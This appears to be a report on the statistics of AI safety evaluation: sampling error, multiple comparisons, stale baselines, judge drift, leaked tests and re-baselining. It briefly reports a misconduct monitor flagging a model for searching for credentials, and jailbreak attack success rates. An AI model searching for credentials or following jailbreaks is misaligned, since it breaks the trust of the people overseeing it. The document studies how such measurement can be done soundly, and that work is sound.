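V3AST-Bench has clusters too, because the same task appears in up to five harnesses. In the worst case, where each task gives the same result in every harness, the paired margins in the table would roughly double to about 7 points. The improvements of 31 and 38 points would still be well outside those margins.

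Running the same prompts again helps less than adding new ones. Miller splits the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) into two parts:

variance = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt ÷ K) ÷ n

where K is the number of runs per prompt. More runs shrink only the second part. For Opus 4.8, the counts that Feng and colleagues publish imply that four runs instead of one narrowed the interval for the average harm rate by only about 8%. Four times as many independent tasks would have halved it. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between prompts.

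How much uncertainty to report also depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

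The margin of error can be much wider for similar tasks in general than for the specific tasks tested. Opus 4.8 caused harm in 19.1% of its runs on V3AST-Bench, with a margin of about ±0.6 points for those same tasks but ±2.6 points for similar tasks, even before allowing for clusters. The narrower margin is appropriate when re-running a fixed test to check whether a provider has changed a model. The wider one is appropriate for release decisions, because they concern what people will ask the model to do.

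### Many comparisons at once

A developer that compares a new model with its predecessor in twelve hazard categories runs twelve tests. If the models are equally safe, the tests are independent, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the developer needs much stronger evidence in each category before reporting a decline.

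Non-inferiority tests have the opposite problem, because safe models can often fail. If a model must pass in all twelve categories, the developer doesn't need this correction, since a model that is too unsafe in any category has at most a 5% chance of passing there. But with 80% power in each category, a model as safe as the baseline would pass all twelve only 7% of the time. To raise that to 80%, a test with a 2% baseline and a tolerance of half a percentage point would need about 22,000 prompts in every category. A regulator might reasonably set a tight tolerance for the overall rate and looser ones for single categories.

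A correction for multiple comparisons is necessary if the developer can choose which results to report. A developer that tries three reference models, or several benchmarks, and reports only the comparison that passed has given an unsafe model several chances to pass by luck. The developer can prevent this by naming the reference model, the benchmarks and the tolerance before the test.

Multiple comparisons also complicate the Astra results. OpenAI's monitor tracks eleven categories of misconduct. It flagged Astra less often than Sol overall, but more often for searching for credentials. With eleven categories, an increase in one could easily be chance. It could also be a real regression, and a new set of tasks would be the best way to find out.

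### Official guidance

Governments have started to turn these methods into guidance. Keller and colleagues recommend that testers state their statistical assumptions, and they demonstrate a statistical model that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system. In tests of 22 language models, this model gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide with a section on analysing and reporting results.

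The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, published a guide for outside evaluators in July 2026. *Best Practice* (2026) advises that baselines "should themselves be statistically robust" and that testers check whether a benchmark has enough items to detect the differences they care about. The guide mainly covers capability tests. It excludes refusal tests, measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results, so it gives no rule for deciding whether a new model's violation rate is acceptably close to its baseline.

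## How baselines go stale and thresholds drift

A baseline score is stale when a like-for-like test would now give a different result. Even a score measured with a good judge and thousands of prompts can mislead a year later. Some scores are still sound after two years, but a change to the test can make a score stale within weeks, as happened to one of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in the GPT-6 Astra card.

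A stale baseline also distorts any pass mark that depends on it. If the reference model would do better today than its published score, a rule that new models must at least match that score will pass some that are less safe than the reference model. If it would do worse, the rule will fail some that are safer. In both cases the threshold has drifted, becoming more lenient or stricter without anyone deciding to change it.

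Four kinds of change make baselines stale, and each can move a pass mark in either direction.

| What has changed | The pass mark becomes more lenient if | The pass mark becomes stricter if |
|---|---|---|
| The model behind a name | The reference model has become safer since its published test | It has become less safe |
| The judge | The judge now flags fewer responses | It now flags more |
| The value of the test | New models have trained on the prompts, or almost every model now gets a near-perfect score | Testers switch to harder prompts and keep the old pass mark |
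| The field | Attackers have found methods that the test leaves out | A benchmark organisation replaces the reference with a safer model |

### A changed model under the same name

In March 2023, GPT-4 directly answered 21 of 100 sensitive questions that it was supposed to decline. In June, a newer version with the same name answered five. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to both versions at the same low temperature and labelled every response by hand. GPT-3.5's count rose from two to eight, though chance could explain a change that small.

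A tester who used GPT-4's March score as the reference would have passed a rival model that answered 10 of the questions, even though GPT-4 itself was answering only five by June. With GPT-3.5 as the reference, a rival that answered five would have failed against the March score but passed against the June score.

No single correction would have brought GPT-4's old scores up to date, because the size of the change depended on how the questions were asked. Between the older and newer versions, GPT-4's rate of direct answers fell 16 points on the plain questions, but it fell 47 points, from 78% to 31%, when Chen and colleagues added a popular jailbreak.

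Some apparent changes in a model come from the way the test handles its output. Between the March and June versions of GPT-4, the share of programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The same study separated real change from chance by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers for one version and 7.0% for the other, while the March and June versions disagreed with each other on 27%.

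Other researchers have monitored models more often. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's responses to questions from 21 benchmarks, some monthly and some daily. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts it reported were below 5%, so large jumps may be the exception. Abraham and Bucknall cite newer methods that let outsiders detect unannounced updates efficiently. These methods can warn testers that a baseline needs checking, but testers still need a safety test to find out whether the model has become safer. Setting the temperature to 0 or fixing the random seed doesn't keep a baseline current, because the provider can still replace the model.

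OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had trained the newer version to respond better to people in distress, and reports that it gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. If the August version fell short in 5% of such conversations (an invented figure), the October version would do so in 1% to 1.75%. A rival model that fell short in 3% would beat the August baseline but still be worse than the model people were using. OpenAI published results for both versions, but the "Silent Updates" audit found that outsiders often can't tell which version a score describes.

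### A changed judge

Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, rates how likely people are to find a text toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. Researchers used it for years to score language model outputs in tests. Its developers retrained it from time to time, often without announcing the change.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 prompts that its creators had scored by September 2020. In the February 2023 rescoring, the toxicity API rated 11,676 prompts as toxic, down from 21,744. That is a drop of 46%, although the paper gives it as 49%. The text hadn't changed, so the whole drop came from changes in the API.

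"On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research" rescored the stored responses of 37 models on HELM, a public leaderboard, using a newer version of Perspective API, a tool that rates text for toxicity. Thirteen models' scores changed, which moved 24 models to a different rank. The share of toxic responses from OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, and the model rose from 35th place to 23rd. HELM had been running for only about six months. Its maintainers had scored each model when they added it, so the leaderboard mixed results from different versions of the API.

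The newer judge gave lower toxicity scores, which made old baselines easier to beat. Suppose a rule required new models to be no more toxic than text-curie-001. A model that scored 10% in April 2023 would have passed against the published baseline of 10.7%, although the same judge would have given text-curie-001 only 9.0%. Fixed thresholds have the same weakness. Under a 10% limit, the same text-curie-001 responses would have failed with the old judge and passed with the new one.

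Copied baselines also distorted research on making models less toxic. UDDIA, one such method, was compared with older methods using scores from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the responses a few months after UDDIA's publication, its average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but it looked worse relative to the other methods than it had before.

Researchers will soon be unable to repeat this exercise. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will close after 31 December 2026. After that, a tester who wants to compare a new model with an old Perspective score will need the old responses so that a different judge can score both sets.

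Language-model judges also change as developers release new versions. The clearest measurements of this come from reviews of scientific papers, not from safety testing. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) asked 20 models to rate submissions to a machine-learning conference from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Each model also estimated each paper's percentile among all submissions, which let Guo find where in that model's ranking a rating of 2 became a 3.

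That boundary was at the 42nd percentile for Claude Opus 4.6 and between the 52nd and 58th for later Opus versions. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Opus 4.6 gave a rating of 3 or 4 to 62%, and Opus 5.5 to only 10%. Ninety-five papers moved down across the boundary and none moved up.

The change of boundary explains only part of this. When Guo asked for a percentile without a rating, Opus 4.6 gave a median of 65 and Opus 5.5 gave 41, so the later version also ranked the papers lower. Two Gemini versions put the boundary in nearly the same place, at the 60th and 62nd percentiles, but the later one placed papers much lower. It rated 15% of 60 papers favourably, compared with 68% for the earlier version. Stating in the prompt that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't fix the problem. Opus 4.6 still rated 92% of one sample favourably, while Opus 5.5 rated 12% favourably.

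These figures don't predict how much a safety judge would change, but many safety judges also rely on a rating and a cutoff. If a new version of the judge rates the same responses differently, the violation rate changes even with the same instructions and cutoff. The order of the results may be more stable than the verdicts. On another 57 papers, the two Opus versions' percentiles correlated at 0.73, although their shares of favourable ratings differed by 44 points.

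The newer judges were stricter here, but a tester can't assume that newer judges always are. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave research proposals to older and newer versions of three open-weight judges. Qwen became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma seemed to become stricter on a specially constructed set, but the change was small and uncertain on the wider pool.

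Mistral's new version gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. A cutoff on either side of that score would pass nearly everything or nearly nothing, and no recalculation could recover the lost distinctions. The same version could still distinguish good work from bad when reviewing code, so a judge's performance on one task may be a poor guide to its performance on another.

Some judge upgrades seem to make little difference. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no significant change in accuracy in any of nine comparisons between neighbouring MiniMax releases. Safety scores could still change, because equally accurate judges can make different kinds of mistakes and so give different violation rates.

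### Tests that leak or become too easy

A test leaks when its prompts or the expected responses get into a model's training data. New models can then do well on the test without being safer in general. If the reference model was trained before the test was published, its baseline has no such advantage. A relative threshold therefore becomes more lenient with each new model trained on the leaked material, even if no developer meant to cheat.

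Guo's results give an idea of how much public material recent models remember. Given only titles, Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of 60 papers from the previous year's conference and was right all 27 times it named a first author. It recognised only 2 of 30 newer submissions and none of 20 invented titles. Safety prompts are less widely discussed than conference papers, but any set that researchers post online can enter training data too.

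Memory can also affect a judge's ratings. Opus 4.6 reported recognising 11 of the older papers and rated all of them favourably, when its usual rates predicted about five favourable ratings. The 11 included three papers that the conference had rejected and one that its authors had withdrawn.

A developer can also make a test less reliable without training on it, by using its results to choose between versions of a model. *ReSI*, the procedure for improving safety over repeated rounds, used the same set of jailbreak prompts to select models and to report final results. The paper warns that these results are not independent evidence. On that set, the attack success rate for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B fell from 72% to 4%. On a different kind of attack, not used in training or selection, it fell from 80.5% to 17%, a smaller but still large reduction.

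Even a secret test loses its value once nearly every model passes. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 system card that recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard set of requests for disallowed content. Because the set "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes" in safety, OpenAI planned to stop publishing it and use the harder Production Benchmarks instead.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results for two open-weight models on both sets. On the standard set, they generally scored within one or two points of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model. On the Production Benchmarks, they tended to do significantly better than o4-mini, except that the smaller model did worse on violent illicit requests. A tester using only the standard set would have missed both the general improvement and the exception.

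Near-perfect scores also make tolerances hard to set, because a tolerance in percentage points becomes too loose and a tolerance set as a ratio becomes too tight. If the reference model gives safe responses to 99.5% of prompts, a new model can produce five times as many violations and still be within a two-point tolerance.

Replacing the test solved this problem for OpenAI, but a model scored only on the standard set can't be compared with one scored only on the Production Benchmarks. Models such as o4-mini and GPT-4o, which have scores on both, provide only a weak link because nearly perfect scores contain little information about how models differ.

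The old pass marks can't be carried over either. Suppose a developer had required 95% safe responses in every category, which a nearly perfect model would meet. GPT-5.5 would miss that mark in six of nine categories on the Production Benchmarks, according to OpenAI's published scores. The mark would have become much stricter only because the prompts were harder.

According to the same card, OpenAI also replaced its jailbreak test before releasing GPT-5.4. The new test uses longer conversations, so jailbreak scores from earlier cards can't serve as baselines for later models. Parts of the Production Benchmarks may soon need replacing too, since all four models in the card scored at least 0.990 on nonviolent illicit behaviour.

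### Attacks that the old test leaves out

A baseline can be an accurate result on a test that no longer covers the main danger. The four models in *ReSI* are an example. Before the extra safety training, one of them, Safin-1, had an attack success rate of 0.25% on HarmBench, the 2024 set of harmful requests. Against X-Teaming, a newer automated attacker that adapts during a conversation, the rate was 64.8%. For Qwen3.6-27B, the two rates were 3.75% and 80.5%.

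Part of this gap comes from how success is counted, because X-Teaming gets many attempts at each goal and needs only one to succeed. But a real attacker can also try again. Treating 0.25% as a sign of acceptable risk assumes that attacks still resemble the HarmBench prompts. A new model could match Safin-1 on HarmBench and be just as vulnerable to the newer method. The threshold now allows more real danger, even though the model, the prompts and the judge haven't changed.

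### Small tolerances that add up

Developers can also loosen a threshold by updating the baseline regularly. If each new model may be slightly worse than the baseline, and each model that passes becomes the next baseline, the permitted losses accumulate. With a tolerance of t percentage points per release, scores can fall by k × t points after k releases, so five releases at 2 points each can lose 10 points. If each release may instead have up to r times the violation rate of the last, the rate can reach r^k times the original after k releases. Three releases at 1.5 times each allow 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 times as many violations.

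The table shows the highest permitted violation rate for a series that starts at 2%.

| Release | 2 points above the previous model | 1.5 times the previous model | 2 points above the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 3.0% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 4.5% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 6.8% | 4% |
| 4 | 10% | 10.1% | 4% |
| 5 | 12% | 15.2% | 4% |

The scores OpenAI reports for sexual content show how easily testers could miss a gradual decline. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave safe responses in 94.0%, 93.3% and 92.5% of cases. A rule that allowed a one-point loss per release would pass both newer models, but GPT-5.5 is 1.5 points below GPT-5.2, and its violation rate is a quarter higher. The earlier GPT-5.1 also scored 93.3%, so chance may explain the whole pattern. When each step is this small, a tester who checks one step at a time will rarely find a significant change.

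The permitted loss is a worst case, and a good statistical test makes it unlikely. If the tester reruns both models each time and compares only their scores, a model that is worse by exactly the tolerance passes about half the time, and five such models in a row all pass about 3% of the time. With a non-inferiority test at the 5% level, the chance that all five pass is about one in three million.

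Repeated attempts remove much of this protection. If a developer has 20 candidate models, each worse by exactly the tolerance, and tests them independently, the chance that at least one passes a non-inferiority test is 64%. A model with a smaller loss is also more likely to pass. One that is worse by half the tolerance passes about a third of the time in a test large enough to pass an equally safe model 80% of the time.

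#### Biocreep in drug trials

Medical researchers call this problem biocreep. Suppose a standard drug cures 70% of patients and a placebo cures 50%. A second drug passes a non-inferiority trial with a margin of 5 points, although its true cure rate is 65%. A third drug passes against the second and cures 60%, and a fourth passes against the third and cures 55%. A fifth drug that was another 5 points worse would be no better than the placebo, even though each trial had found the new drug acceptably close to the previous one.

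Researchers can prevent this by comparing each new drug with one that has beaten a placebo, and by choosing a margin that preserves much of that benefit. They also have to assume that the standard drug still works as well as it did in its original trials. If bacteria have become resistant to an antibiotic, a new drug that only matches it may be nearly useless. A safety baseline has the same weakness when attackers learn to defeat the reference model.

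Safety testers usually have no equivalent of a placebo group to show how far a decline has gone. The nearest would be a version of the model without safety training. A developer that tests only successive releases can't tell how much of the original benefit of that training is left.

#### How ReSI limits the accumulation

*ReSI* mostly avoids this problem, even though it repeats the cycle of training and comparison up to three times. Each new version must be safer than the current one on that round's main safety test. It may score up to 3 percentage points lower than the original model on following instructions, and up to 3 lower on complying with harmless requests. The permitted loss on each is therefore still 3 points after three rounds, whereas measuring from the current model would have allowed 9.

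The choice between measuring a drop from the original model or the current one could have changed the result for one version of Qwen3.6-27B. That version failed because it followed instructions correctly on 92% of a small set of prompts, compared with 98% for the original model. If the drop had been measured from the current model, and that model had already fallen to 95%, the same version would have passed.

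Only one tolerance is set relative to the current model. If the attack success rate on the first set of jailbreak prompts starts below 5%, it may rise by up to 2 percentage points, or at most two more successes on the 128 prompts used for this check. The rise can't continue for long if the 5% condition applies afresh in each round. A model with six successes could go to eight, or 6.25%, but it would then have to improve on the first set in the next round.

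The final results show no such rise. On a larger set of 2,000 prompts of the same kind, the rate fell for all four models, to between 0.35% and 2.6%. However, 128 prompts are too few to enforce a two-point tolerance precisely, because at a rate of 5% the standard error of a single score is about 1.9 points.

### References that keep improving

A threshold can also become stricter while the tested model stays the same. Under AILuminate's relative grades, for example, a safer reference lowers the limits for every other system. Similarly, if a rule requires each model to be at least as safe as the best so far, a model that once passed will fail as soon as a safer one appears.

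There are good reasons to tighten safety thresholds over time. If a model gains users, attempts at misuse probably rise too, so each attempt has to become less likely to succeed just to keep the expected harm the same. Attackers also improve. And once safer models are available at a similar price and quality, buyers have less reason to accept the risk of an older one.

The main argument against raising a threshold as better models are released is that an unchanged model is no more dangerous than it was last year, at least if its users and attackers are the same. A company might have to replace the model in its product because a competitor released a better one. The developer of a small, cheap model might never match the best large one, even if its model was safe enough for its purpose.

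A reference that can only improve also tends to preserve lucky scores. Suppose six equally safe models take the same test, one after another, and each must score no worse than the best so far. The sixth passes only if it has the best score of the six, so it fails about five times in six even though it is as safe as the others. A requirement to improve also becomes impossible to meet near zero violations, because a model with no violations can't have fewer. This is why *ReSI* has to switch to a second set of attacks when few of the first succeed.

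There is also a case for letting a threshold become more lenient. An old baseline may have a low violation rate only because the reference model refused too much. Chen and colleagues found that the share of opinion questions GPT-4 was willing to answer fell from 97.6% to 22.1% between March and June 2023, while the model became safer on sensitive questions. A successor that answered more harmless questions but had slightly more violations might be the better model overall. Some tolerance is also necessary because scores vary by chance. Without it, a model exactly as safe as its predecessor would fail about half the time.

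These reasons justify a tolerance in each comparison, but not adding the tolerances together. Chance errors don't accumulate in one direction over five releases unless the models are getting worse, and a developer can correct excessive refusals once. An accidentally tightened threshold mostly hurts developers and their customers, who have good reason to notice and complain. When a threshold loosens by accident, the people at risk are often outsiders who never see the scores, so a developer that wants a more lenient threshold should have to say so and give its reasons.

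## How to replace a stale baseline

Re-baselining means replacing an old baseline score with a new one. Done well, it also measures how the two scores relate, so testers can still compare new models with those tested before the change. The table lists four methods, from cheapest to most expensive.

| Method | What it repairs | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Re-score stored responses | A changed judge, a wrong answer key or a mistake in the calculation | The old responses |
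| Re-run the old model on the new test | Changed prompts, settings or harness as well | Access to the old model |
| Run both tests side by side for a period | The missing link between old and new scores | Two sets of runs for every model in that period |
| Link the scores statistically | Gaps where models took different tests | Many models that took more than one test |

### Re-scoring without running the model again

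Suppose a tester has kept a model's 1,200 responses and rescores them with a new judge. The old judge flagged 24 of them and the new judge flags 36, so the baseline rises from 2% to 3% solely because the judge changed. The tester should check both judges against human labels before adopting the new figure, since the new judge may make more mistakes.

The same method can correct a wrong answer key. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about the rules that Australian doctors must follow. Each model answered once unaided and once with the text of the relevant rule. The key for one question, on how long to treat a patient after rheumatic fever, came from a 2017 article that a 2020 guideline had replaced. Nineteen models had been marked wrong for giving the current answer. Epstein corrected the key and re-scored the stored unaided answers, which raised or lowered scores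 by 0.7 percentage points. A new key could not make the aided answers valid, because the models had read the outdated rule, so Epstein recorded all 28 of those answers as unmeasured.

Correcting one question can matter when a score is close to a pass mark. Under Epstein's rule, models fail if the leading model's whole 95% confidence interval lies below 95% accuracy. GPT-6 Astra Pro had 126 of 137 unaided answers right before the correction and 127 after, and the result was undecided both times. If one of the answers marked right had turned out to be wrong because of another error in the answer key, the original result would have become a fail. The corrected result would become a fail only after two such errors.

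Sometimes the responses and the judge are both fine and the mistake is in the statistics. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the calculation had mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves. The penalty flattened every curve, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. When METR removed it on 3 March 2026, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, and earlier models' horizons changed less.

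With a threshold of ten hours, the fix could have moved a model from 12 hours to 9.6, below the threshold, although the model itself had not changed. A comparison against a relative threshold would also have been distorted if the tester calculated the new model's horizon with the corrected method but copied the reference model's from an old table. The new model's horizon could then have been up to 25% longer than the reference model's and still appeared equal to it.

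Other defensible choices would have changed the result by more than the mistake did. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of just under 12 hours on all the tasks, and just over 7 hours when METR left out the tasks with public descriptions. METR also tried altering the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this was better than its real performance, its horizon fell to 9 hours because the fitted curve became steeper. A time-horizon threshold should therefore specify how the horizon is calculated as well as the number of hours.

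ARC Prize changed the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, within weeks of its launch. According to the *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), ARC Prize compared a model's efficiency on each level with that of the second-best human until 14 April, when it switched to the median human, who is easier to match. It also raised the maximum score per level from 1.0 to 1.15 times the human baseline and updated 15 of the games.

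ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark gave the best launch score as 0.37% in its March version, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 0.50% in its April revision, for Claude Opus 4.6. The revised score would have crossed a fixed threshold of 0.4%, which the original score did not reach. If a developer had promised extra safety tests once a model doubled the best launch score, the trigger would have risen from 0.74% to 1.00%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% within six months, so a model would soon have passed either trigger. On a benchmark where scores rise more slowly, changing the baseline by a third could determine whether many models reach the trigger. Records of old games would be enough to rescore a model with the new human baseline and cap, but not to tell how it would have played the updated games.

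### Running the old model on the new test

Re-scoring often can't fix a badly designed question. In AusClinBench, some models lost marks for correct answers worded differently from the key, such as "the entire limb" for "entire_limb". Epstein made nine such questions multiple-choice and ran every model on them again. In the original run, models had been marked wrong on those nine questions in 107 cases even when given the rule. Re-scoring with a program that ignored differences in capitals, dashes and similar details would have fixed 25 of those cases. After the re-run, only 16 remained.

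Re-running only the changed questions takes much less work than repeating the whole test. The table, adapted from Epstein's release history, shows which changes made new scores no longer comparable with earlier ones.

| Release | Change | Comparable with the previous release? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, July 2026 | First run, ten models | – |
| 1.1, September | Fifteen models added, two questions repaired | No |
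| 1.2, September | Nine more questions converted, all models re-run on them | No |
| 1.3, October | Two models added | Yes |
| 1.4, October | One model added | Yes |
| 1.4.1, October | One key corrected, stored answers re-scored | Except on that question |

Between releases 1.1 and 1.2, every model's unaided score rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points. If a buyer had required new models to match a reference model's score from release 1.1, a model tested on release 1.2 could have passed despite being up to 4.8 points less accurate than the reference. A fixed pass mark would have become easier to reach by a similar amount.

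The new questions may also measure something different, because recognising a right answer in a list is easier than producing it. Epstein can't separate this effect from the removal of the wording penalty. On one converted question, the share of models with the right unaided answer rose from 0% to 96%. The models may already have been able to answer it, or seeing the right answer in the list may have helped them. Re-running old and new models on the new test makes their scores comparable with each other, but it doesn't show that a given score means the same as it did on the old test.

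Testers can re-run only models that are still available. When METR revised its time-horizon test in January 2026, it produced new estimates for 14 of the 33 models it had estimated before. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), some of the other 19 were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and some had never been near the frontier. METR used its old harness to test two models on the new tasks shortly before their developer withdrew them. If a benchmark organisation waits until its new test is finished to re-run its reference model, the model may no longer be available.

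An open-weight model is a good choice of reference because a tester can keep a copy. The copy has to be exact. Hosting companies may store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, which can change its responses. Several hosts served some of the open-weight models in AusClinBench, and Epstein did not record what precision they used. Small open models tend to be less capable than the best commercial ones, so they make poor references for dangerous-capability tests at the frontier.

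The best substitute for a withdrawn hosted model is an archive of its full responses, along with the prompts and settings used. The archive is little use for tests where a person or program reacts to each response, because it won't contain responses to new follow-up questions.

### Running both tests side by side

A benchmark organisation can run every new model, and as many old ones as possible, on both versions of a test for a limited period. This costs roughly twice as much as running one version, but it directly measures how changing the test affects each model's score. The EU Code allows six months to replace a discredited reference, which would be enough time if the new test were ready at the start.

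METR had to separate the effects of two changes. Its new version increased the total number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It also moved from METR's own harness, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. The table shows some of the estimates, in minutes.

| Model | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
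| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

To find out how much of this came from the harness, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. On the new tasks, its horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. The new tasks therefore changed o3's horizon more than the new harness did. METR reached the same conclusion overall, though chance variation between runs also contributed.

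No single conversion factor would work for these scores, because GPT-4's fell by a third or more while GPT-5's rose by half. Among models released since 2023, the time horizon also doubled faster on the new version, every 131 days instead of every 165. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and accepts "this slight change in the quantity being estimated" to get a better test.

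METR's longest trend line uses old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and new ones for later models. This keeps the early history but joins results from two different tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current results, keeps versions 1.0 and 1.1 as separate labelled series, so a regulator can check which version a threshold refers to.

### Translating a pass mark

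Once several models have scores on both the old and new tests, a tester can work out which score on the new test corresponds to the old pass mark. Suppose three models, A, B and C, take an old safety test and a harder new one. The old pass mark was a violation rate of at most 2.5%, so A and B passed and C failed. The last two columns show two possible sets of results on the new test.

| Model | Old test | New test, same order | New test, different order |
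|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| B | 2% | 5% | 4% |
| C | 4% | 11% | 6% |

When the order stays the same, the tester can place the new mark in proportion between B and C. The old mark of 2.5% lies a quarter of the way from B's 2% to C's 4%, so the new mark lies a quarter of the way from 5% to 11%:

5% + 0.25 × (11% − 5%) = 6.5%

If the tester kept the old 2.5% instead, all three models would fail, including the two that had passed.

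Chance error in the scores used to calculate the translated mark also affects the mark itself. The new mark should be 7.4% if B's true rate on the old test was 1.5%, but 5% if it was 2.5%. With 1,200 prompts, an error of half a percentage point is only a little more than one standard error, so a careful tester would use more prompts or more than three models.

Marks outside the range of the tested models are even less certain. A fixed limit of 0.1%, like the one for AILuminate's top grade, is far below A's 1%. Extending a straight line through A and B gives a new limit of 1.2%. Drawing the line on a logarithmic scale, which assumes that rates change in proportion, gives about 0.55%. The data from these three models can't show which is right.

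When the versions rank the models differently, as in the last column, the old mark can't be translated to the new version. The new mark would have to be at least 9% to pass A, but then C, at 6%, would pass too. With 1,200 prompts on each test, A and C probably didn't change places by chance. The two tests probably measure different weaknesses. Someone then has to decide which weakness matters for the risk in question and set a new mark for it, with little guidance from the old one.

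Suppose a rule written before METR's revision required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above two hours. That threshold lies between the old estimates for o3 (94 minutes) and GPT-5 (138 minutes), which the revision raised to 121 and 214 minutes. Interpolating between the new estimates gives an equivalent threshold of about 175 minutes. If the threshold had stayed at two hours, o3 would have crossed it by one minute in January 2026, even though the model hadn't changed. The new threshold is still rough, because the 95% interval for GPT-5's new estimate runs from 117 to 480 minutes.

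### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Statistical linking can extend this method to dozens of tests, even when no model has taken all of them. The research group Epoch AI does this for its Epoch Capabilities Index, the public index behind the trend threshold of Anterola and colleagues. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat papers of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula:

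score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's formula. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores.

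Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example that can be used to translate a pass mark from one benchmark to another. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an index value of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. If a developer ran extra safety tests on models that reached 59% on WeirdML and then switched to ARC-AGI, the equivalent trigger would be 72%. A model with an index value of 140 should score higher on WeirdML (39%) than on ARC-AGI (25%), so adding 13 points to every WeirdML score would be wrong for less capable models.

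#### What the method assumes

Two benchmarks can be linked directly only if some of the same models have scores on both. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Some scores came from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models, so the index can reflect differences between harnesses as well as differences in capability.

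The formula also needs a fixed scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope, so two separate fits could give the same model very different values. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a rough plan to keep those values as Epoch AI adds benchmarks.

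Epoch AI periodically updates the data and estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so new results for one model can change an old model's index value even if nobody has tested the old model again. A model might cross a threshold of 155 in one edition and not in the next. To avoid this, a regulator could specify the edition, or recalculate the index values of both the new model and the reference model from the same data.

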